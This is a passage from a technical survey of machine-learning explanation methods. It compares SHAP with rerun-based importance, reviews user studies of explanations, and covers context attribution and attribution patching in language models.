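They convert absolute SHAP values into shares of the total in the same way and compare the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if no feature has a positive share in both. The table gives the results, with accuracy as the performance measure for the first four datasets.

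| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Wine | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Census income | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic fraud | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Over the first four datasets, the average similarity was between 0.79 and 0.84, depending on the performance measure. Dineen and colleagues rank logistic regression first. It varied least, but its average of 0.84 was lower than the 0.87 for nearest neighbours in their table. Similarity was lowest on the census data, where it also depended heavily on the performance measure. For nearest neighbours, it was 0.90 with accuracy but 0.26 with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

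Dineen and colleagues attribute the neural network's 0.43 on the fraud data to too few fraudulent examples. All five models were only 58% to 66% accurate on this dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

More data did not reliably improve agreement. For a neural network on samples of the census data, similarity fell from 0.70 with 1,000 rows to 0.49 with 4,000, then rose to 0.87 with 32,000. In the main comparison, which used the full dataset of 48,842 rows, it was 0.51.

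### What this agreement is worth

Cosine similarity can be high even when two rankings conflict. If one method gives three features shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the order is reversed but the similarity is 0.76. An average of about 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree on which features matter. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found the same problem across repeated SHAP runs, where the top-ranked features changed even though measures based on the size of the scores suggested stability.

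Dineen and colleagues also measured the overlap between the top k features on each list, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For the top ten features, the overlap averaged 0.84 and was always above 0.5. However, the wine data have only 13 features, so any two top-ten lists share at least seven, which gives an overlap of at least 7/13, or 0.54. The result is stronger evidence of agreement for the breast cancer data, which have 30 features.

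Multiplying by a factor also favours some features over others. SHAP gave sepal length almost no importance in the iris data, while the reruns gave it a noticeable share. Sepals in this dataset are between 4.3 and 7.9 cm long, so halving their length puts every flower outside the range of the data. Petal widths start at 0.1 cm, so many remain within the range when halved. So at least part of sepal length's dynamic score probably comes from extrapolation.

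Even perfect agreement would show nothing about interactions, because the method changes one feature at a time and reduces the outputs to one share per feature. For example, if the data are symmetric in two inputs, each input of AND, OR or the average gets a share of one half, unless the scores are zero. The cosine similarity is then 1 in all three cases, although the interactions differ. Using accuracy loses more information, since accuracy doesn't change when an applicant's estimate falls from 85% to 60% if the bank approves everyone above 50%.

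These results are compatible with SHAP's near-chance performance in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, which concerned small changes in single cases rather than rankings over a dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on pairs of models with similar accuracy, checking whether the scores fitted the models' responses to changed features. For both methods, the scores failed this check in about 14% of the pairs to which it applied.

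### The disagreement problem

Scoring methods also disagree with each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which signs, but almost none compared the sizes of the scores.

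Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks income (+), age (−) and debt (−) in that order, and another ranks income (+), debt (−) and age (+).

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-k lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
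| Signed rank agreement | Same position and same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

The study applied six feature-scoring methods to models of tabular data, news text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news text, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring patches. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when scoring pixels.

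In a second study, 25 people compared conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, often because of the theory behind it or because the result matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

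Sarpong and Commey object that many of these conflicts are not errors. A plain gradient and a SHAP value measure different quantities, so they need not match. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features, and treat missing features the same way.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two methods explain the same output and replace missing features in the same way, any remaining difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions. In the loan model, for example, the job's leave-one-out score is 20 points higher than what the job adds to the reference, and those 20 points are the interaction. If the methods differ only in that one uses marginal replacement and the other conditional, the difference in scores comes from dependence between the features.

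Their algorithm splits the data into regions where the methods agree. For boosted trees that predict bike rentals, one split left 30% of the original disagreement between ICE curves and their average. Two levels of splits left 12%, and three left 4%. The same depths reduced the disagreement between marginal and conditional permutation importance to 26%, 6% and 3% of its original level. Effects that change smoothly can need many more regions.

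Agreement between methods is harder to interpret. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between LIME and two versions of SHAP as a practical sign of robustness, though not as proof that the model has learned something true. Both versions of SHAP estimate Shapley values, so a match between them adds little independent evidence. SHAP's explanations can also change when the model is retrained or SHAP is run again. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* attributes more of this variation to retraining for small datasets and to SHAP's random sampling for larger ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP can also give different explanations for different kinds of model that make the same predictions.

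### Which explanations help people predict a model?

Loan applicants and patients usually can't run the model on a new case, so researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict its output. Few studies directly compare scores with reruns, and few of those measure how well people can make such predictions.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected 2,166 answers from 32 students. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new ones. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and its output, and predicted the output for an edited version. Students took each test first without explanations and then with them, so the difference measures the explanations' effect.

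The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The path to a counterfactual is the closest to a rerun because it shows a series of edits and the model's output after each one. Prototypes are similar known cases.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
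| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Path to a counterfactual | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Two of the 20 results showed a benefit. LIME helped with tabular data, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. The other 18 are compatible with no effect, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The intervals are too wide to say whether LIME is better than the counterfactual path. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly.

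Additive scores can fail to predict what happens when words are replaced. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing three words with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" made the rating negative. LIME had given each of the original words a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so its scores gave no sign of this change. LIME measures the effect of removing words, and its scores contain no information about the words that replace them.

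*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) use the same before-and-after design for language models. The first compares the model's own reasons with feature scores put into words.

### What-if tools and counterfactuals

What-if tools let people change inputs and see the new output. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes one that requires no programming. The tool's designers removed some of the automatic updates because users found the constant changes confusing. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) reports that editing bird photographs helped participants form rules about the model that classified them, but that participants sometimes found the controls confusing.

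The evidence that what-if tools, which rerun the model on changed inputs, improve understanding comes mostly from users' own ratings. In *Outcome-Explorer* (2021), users rated their understanding at 6.11 with a what-if tool and 4.34 with SHAP. The tool also displayed a diagram of how the features affect each other, so the reruns may not explain the whole difference. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and see the new predictions and explanations. Afterwards they predicted the model's output only slightly better than by guessing, and explanations did not improve their accuracy, even for a linear model. This result does not show how much the editing itself helped.

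The largest direct comparison is by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. They randomly assigned 236 online participants to receive no explanation, SHAP scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature rather than one value. The model was a random forest that predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000.

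| Task | Result compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimate the true price after seeing the AI's prediction (20 houses) | Error smaller by 0.16 standard deviations with intervals (p < 0.05), 0.12 with single counterfactuals (p = 0.08) and 0.10 with SHAP (p = 0.16) |
| Predict what the AI would predict (20 houses) | No significant difference for any group |
| Choose whether to rely on the AI (30 houses) | Significantly more reliance with intervals, but only when all features were visible |

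Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, and no type helped people predict the AI. These results don't establish their conclusion that interval explanations are superior for understanding. The smaller errors in the first task could also have come from participants trusting the AI more. They could see its prediction, which was usually more accurate than their own, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

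Participants in a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones (p = 0.015).

In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants drew conclusions that the explanations did not support, which may be why neither approach has a clear advantage. Given scores, four participants took the sign of a feature's score as the direction to change the feature. Given counterfactuals, four inferred a feature's effect on the original prediction from the direction of the suggested change. ICE curves correctly show how the output changes for one applicant, but all participants tried to rank the features by the curves' slopes or shapes, and some assumed the same curves applied to other applicants.

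## How are interactions measured in language models, where inputs are many and each run is costly?

A laptop can run a ten-feature house-price model on every subset of its features in moments. A language model that answers a question from a few encyclopedia articles may have 100 sentences in its prompt. Those sentences have about 10³⁰ subsets, and each run of a large model takes noticeable time and money. Methods for language models can therefore try only a tiny share of these subsets, and they differ in what they assume about the rest.

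### Turning a prompt into features

To explain a language model's output, we first divide the prompt into features, such as words, sentences or whole documents. Larger features need fewer runs but give a coarser answer. We can then remove a feature by deleting its text or replacing it with a mask symbol. In an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), masking "never" in the review "Her acting never fails to impress" changes the model's rating from positive to negative. Masking, like shuffling columns in a table, may produce inputs unlike those the model normally receives.

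We also need a number to compare across runs. A classifier already returns one, usually a logit, which is its score before rescaling into a probability. A chatbot returns text, so most researchers keep its original answer fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to that answer when part of the prompt is removed. This number can be misleading, because it also falls when the model would give the same answer in different words.

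### Leave-one-out and duplicate passages

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage sᵢ as

score(sᵢ) = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except sᵢ)

A context of 100 passages takes 101 runs. The score is easy to interpret, but it fails when two passages contain the same information. Suppose passages A and B both state the answer to a question, and the model behaves as follows (the figures are invented).

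| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the original answer | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Only A | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Only B | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.30 |

Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Removing both lowers the logarithm by 2.20. The four-run contrast gives an interaction of −2.20, the same pattern as for the OR function. Real passages usually paraphrase each other instead of matching exactly, so their scores are only close to zero.

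Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that a repeated passage should not receive extra credit. Their method, RISE, scores each passage by how much information it provides about the output given the rest of the context. In their example, two people tell a walker to turn left and a third disagrees. The researchers want the first person to get most of the credit for the left turn and the second almost none.

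But their own formula doesn't give this result. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, so the advice the walker followed gets no credit. They also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the other scores unchanged. This can't be true of an exact copy, since A scores above zero on its own but zero once B is added. As with conditional permutation and LOCO, a score of zero therefore doesn't mean that a passage is safe to delete.

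A passage can also score near zero because the model learned its content in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage about an old version of a programming library. The passage supports the model's answer, but the model may give the same answer without it. To test this, they compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after models were trained on some of them. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

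Trinh and colleagues count this change as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. The lower score may still be correct for the retrained model, which no longer depends on the passage to produce the answer. A low leave-one-out score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model learned the same information in training.

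### Cheaper estimates of leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out in three main ways. One is to reuse stored results. A typical language model reads from left to right, so its internal results for a word depend only on the text up to that point. If we remove passage 60, the results for the first 59 passages are still valid. Reusing them halves the computation on average without changing the scores.

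Researchers can also search in stages. For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, they remove each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the highest scores, and then remove each of the 20 remaining sentences in turn from the shortened text. This takes 30 runs instead of 100. Because 20 of these runs use the shortened text, the computation falls by a factor of almost eight.

The third way is to use a smaller model from the same family to measure how probable the large model's answer is. Replacing a model of 70 billion parameters with one of 8 billion cuts the computation to about a ninth. The small model can also be used to screen passages first. In one test, the half it scored highest contained 90% of the important passages. Together, these techniques can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so scoring the context takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate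 the answer.

The search in stages assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the two had a correlation of 0.97. This assumption fails for duplicates. If A and B are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph changes nothing, and the search may discard both. If they are in the same paragraph, the paragraph scores 2.20 while each sentence scores zero. Comparing a paragraph's score with the sum of its sentences' scores can reveal redundancy with little compute.

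Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values from a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm removes tokens (words or parts of words) gradually:

1. Give each token a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), and weaken the model's attention to the token accordingly.
2. Calculate the slope of the output with respect to every weight at the full prompt, which takes one backward pass. If the output changed in a straight line, these slopes would be enough to predict the effect of each removal.
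3. To correct for curvature, choose a random direction that changes all the weights together, and calculate how each token's slope changes along it. Multiply this change by the token's own share of the direction. Averaged over many directions, the effects of the other tokens cancel out and the token's own curvature remains. Higher-order terms work similarly.
4. Remove the tokens with the least certain estimates one by one, to get their exact values.

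For an error of about ε, the number of runs is at most proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

and never needs to exceed the number of tokens. If ε is 0.01, the formula gives about 215, to be multiplied by an unspecified constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

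The guarantee holds with 99% probability if the model is stable. Stability is defined using the Taylor series of the output in the weights. For every positive number B, the combined size of all terms of order r must be at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α(B) doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. This means the terms that involve many removals at once must shrink faster than any fixed exponential rate.

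The evidence that language models are stable is still limited. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and tested the algorithm on a small retrieval task. Each of their runs takes more computation than an ordinary one and requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. The algorithm estimates leave-one-out scores, so even accurate estimates are close to zero for duplicate passages.

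### Linear surrogates

Masking several passages at once reveals duplicates, because some runs then lack both copies. ContextCite, as Trinh and colleagues describe it, masks random parts of the context, runs the model on each version, and fits a sparse linear surrogate to the outputs. A common way to fit such a surrogate is the LASSO, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most weights to zero. If only a few passages matter, the LASSO can find them with fewer runs than there are passages.

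For the duplicates, fitting a linear surrogate to all four prompts without a penalty gives A and B a weight of 1.10 each. This shows that both passages matter, but it wrongly predicts that removing one of them lowers the logarithm by 1.10. Researchers measure such errors by the surrogate's faithfulness over masked versions of the prompt:

R² = 1 − Σ (prediction − output)² / Σ (output − average output)²

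The table gives R² for four explanations of the duplicates. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that. The leave-one-out predictions start from the full prompt and subtract the scores of the missing passages. The Shapley predictions start from the empty context and add the scores of the passages present.

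| Explanation | Score of A and of B | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −0.33 |
| Shapley values | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Linear surrogate | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Linear surrogate with an interaction term | 1.10, and −2.20 for the pair once both are present | 1 |

In the last row, the effect of one passage depends on whether the other is present, so the surrogate's weights need a convention. If the pair's term counts only when both passages are present, each single weight is 2.20. Averaging over whether the other passage is present gives the 1.10 in the table. No choice of two weights can raise a linear surrogate's fit above 0.67, however many times we run the model.

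### Searching for a few large interactions

With 100 features, there are about 79 million sets of up to five, far too many to test one by one. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, relies on the assumption that only a few of these sets matter. It writes the output as a sum of terms whose signs depend on the mask:

f(mask) = Σ over all sets k of F(k) × (−1)^(number of masked features in k)

This is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. If we measure the duplicates' output as a change from the full prompt, the constant is −0.55, the terms for A and B are 0.55 each, and the term for the pair is −0.55. Masking A reverses the signs of A's term and the pair's term, so the total stays at 0. Masking both reverses the signs of A's and B's terms but not the pair's, so the total is −2.20.

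SPEX finds the large terms by choosing masks that group terms into sums. For example, if every mask in a batch either keeps both features 1 and 2 or masks both, the terms for {1} and {2} always have the same sign, so we can measure only their sum from that batch. Since most terms are close to zero, such a sum usually contains at most one large term.

To find out which term it is, SPEX repeats the batch with some features switched from masked to kept, or the reverse. If switching feature 1 in every mask reverses the sign of the sum, the large term contains feature 1. SPEX switches features in groups chosen by an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. For 100 features, a few dozen extra batches are enough to identify the features in the term, even if some of the signs are wrong, whereas switching each feature separately would take 100. The algorithm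 subtracts each term it finds, which often leaves another large term alone in its sum, and continues until it finds no more.

This takes about 20,000 runs for 100 features. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give one score per feature. For "never fails", such methods give both words positive scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction. In a question with 128 sentences of context, the largest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

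They also used SPEX to investigate why GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, gave wrong answers 92.1% of the time on a changed version of the trolley problem. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the new one, though one example can't establish this.

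### Letting decision trees find the interactions

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that when a set of features has a large Fourier term, the sets formed by removing one feature usually have large terms too. For 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, more than 80% of these smaller sets were also among the largest terms. Decision trees are good at finding this pattern because they split on one feature first and then look for others that matter within each branch.

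ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Mask random subsets of the features and run the language model on each version.
2. Fit boosted decision trees that predict the output from which features are present.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms, and keep only the largest, typically about 200.
4. Optionally, refit the sizes of these terms to the original outputs.

The third step needs no further runs of the language model. For the duplicates, a tree could ask whether A is present and, if not, whether B is. Only the branch where both are missing has a nonzero output, −2.20. Let a and b be 1 for a passage that is present and −1 for one that is masked. The branch is then

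−2.20 × (1 − a)/2 × (1 − b)/2 = −0.55 + 0.55a + 0.55b − 0.55ab

which gives the same four terms as before. Software does this for every branch of every tree and adds up the results.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and image captions, with between 60 and 512 features per input. They used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n features, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features. On average, ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO. The gap widened with more runs, because a linear surrogate like the LASSO can't represent interactions however much data it has. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the larger numbers of runs.

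The method can fail if a large interaction has no smaller ones within it. The earlier product of three features is an example, and Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on such functions. A user can detect the problem by measuring R² on new masks, but a low value doesn't show which interactions are missing.

### Correcting the trees' errors

Even a good set of trees doesn't match the language model exactly, so its interactions are slightly wrong. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, add a correction. Their method, ProxySHAP, uses the fact that the interactions of a sum of two functions are the sums of their interactions:

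interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

The method calculates the first part exactly by going through the trees' branches. This is much faster than ProxySPEX's conversion, which can require four times as much computation for each extra level of a tree. The method estimates the second part from the trees' errors on prompts the language model has already processed, so the correction requires no extra runs. If the trees predict −2.00 instead of −2.20 when both duplicates are missing, the trees give an interaction of −2.00, and the errors contribute the remaining −0.20.

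When there are many features, however, the available runs cover only a tiny share of the subsets, and the estimate of the second part becomes noisy. For interactions among up to k of n features, Thies and colleagues' bound on the variance grows in proportion to

nᵏ⁻¹ / number of runs

With 100 features, the number of runs should therefore be well above 100 for pairs, 10,000 for sets of three and a million for sets of four. In their tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction made estimates of pairwise interactions much more accurate when there were few features and many runs. For interactions among three or more features, it often increased the error, even with a moderate number of features. They recommend using it mainly with fewer than 30 features, which rules out most long prompts.

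Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs, and images with text, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, often by orders of magnitude. The errors are distances from the exact interaction index; they don't measure how well the explanation predicts the model's outputs. Even an exact index can spread one large interaction over pairs that don't interact by themselves, as with the three-way AND.

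### Running every combination of five components

Features can be components of an AI agent as well as pieces of text. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, treated five components as yes-or-no features: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. Five features have only 32 combinations, so Liu could run them all and calculate exact Shapley values. The main test used Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions that require combining facts from several articles. Liu scored the answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu also repeated the study on school-level mathematics problems.

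| Component | Shapley value, article questions | Shapley value, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Self-reflection | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Over ten repetitions of the article questions, tool use alone scored 0.233, while all five components together scored 0.177. In mathematics, the best combination was tool use, structured reasoning and self-reflection, which got 43% correct, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tool use alone.

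The components interact. Adding self-reflection to tool use lowered the score on article questions from 0.233 to 0.193, but self-reflection has a slightly positive Shapley value, so it must help in some other combinations. The Shapley values are still a good guide to which components to keep. Keeping every component with a positive value scores 0.220 on the article questions, which is not significantly below the best result, and 42% in mathematics, one percentage point below the best.

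An additive formula with one weight per component explained 91.6% of the variance among the 32 combinations on the article questions. When Liu left out each combination in turn and predicted it from the others, the formula explained 87.2%. Adding a term for each pair of components raised the variance explained across all 32 combinations to 93.7%, but lowered it to 74.8% for the left-out combinations. Liu concludes that one can judge each component independently.

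That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Much of the fit comes from tool use, since combinations with it averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043. A formula with 16 weights is also likely to fit noise in only 32 data points, so its poor predictions don't show that the interactions are unimportant. The interactions also vary between models. In a single run of each, adding self-reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's by the same amount. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations tested all scored between 0.395 and 0.398.

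### Interactions and prompt sensitivity

Small changes in wording can change a language model's answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used interactions to study why in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They treated the words of a multiple-choice question and its options as features, and the surrounding template as fixed. They calculated the interactions under two templates with the same meaning, such as one with "Answers" and one with "ANSWERS". A question with 13 such words has 8,192 masked versions for each template.

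For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions changed sign. In the examined cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions still changed sign or changed considerably in size.

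Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found less sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. Models that use all their parameters for every word were also less sensitive than those that use only some. These four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words, and interactions among many words remained the most sensitive.

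Part of this sensitivity may come from the arithmetic, since computing an interaction among many features amplifies small changes in the outputs it combines. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier terms for SPEX partly because they don't amplify noise in this way. Qin and colleagues also cite a theorem that the interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked input. But the theorem holds for any function, as does the functional decomposition, so it doesn't show that the model reasons by combining these particular words.

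### Changing the inside of the network

Researchers use the same two approaches to study a network's internal components, such as its attention heads, which move information between words. Butler and colleagues switched off sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. The model was more accurate when it kept the heads chosen by ProxySPEX than when it kept those chosen by the LASSO.

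Activation patching compares two similar prompts. In a common test, one prompt is a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna", and the other prompt has different names. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the output of a single component with its value from the other prompt, and recomputes everything after it. The component's effect is the change in the model's preference for the correct name.

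Each component takes a separate run, and large models have thousands of attention heads and far more neurons. Attribution patching avoids these runs by using the gradient. If a component's value is a, the replacement changes it by δ, and M is the output of interest, then

- exact effect: M(a + δ) − M(a)
- estimate: gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ

One backward pass gives an estimate of each component's effect. The estimate is exact if M changes linearly. If M(a) = a² and a changes from 1 to 2, the estimate is 2, but the exact effect is 3.

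Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of this error in practice. They also tested a correction that adds half the curvature times δ². The correction gives exactly 3 in the example and requires one more backward pass. Dividing the change into several steps and correcting each one improves accuracy. The table gives the average error for the five most influential components, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

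| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but it hardly helps with facts. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error for names because the change in the component was too large. These errors can also hide important components. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

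Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to non-linear processing after the component, rather than within it. Some previously suspected causes seem less important. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing layer normalisation, a non-linear rescaling step, from GPT-2 didn't make attribution patching more accurate. Attention can also cause errors, because an attention weight close to zero has almost no gradient even if a large change would make it matter. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole internal state, so most of that effect didn't depend on changes in those weights.

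The quality of the estimate can differ greatly even between models of the same type. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared exact and estimated effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, where the estimates were practically useless.

A few exact runs can reveal and reduce such failures. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example, and that many components' errors had the same sign. They therefore measure a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to all the other estimates. They use the remaining runs to measure the components with the largest estimated effects. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using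 all the runs on the components with the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%.

Exact reruns can also be hard to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 on the names task, where activation patching identified the same attention heads as earlier research. Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents internal activity as a combination of a few learned features, and selected fifteen features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 logits, but with all fifteen removed at once, the model still chose the correct name in 98% of prompts.

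One likely reason is redundancy, as with the duplicate passages. The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the internal activity, so the rest may contain information about the names. Each feature responds mainly to one name, so removing all fifteen probably affects only one or two active features in any given prompt. The model also normally preferred the correct name by 3.73 logits, so a loss of 0.7 would rarely change its answer.
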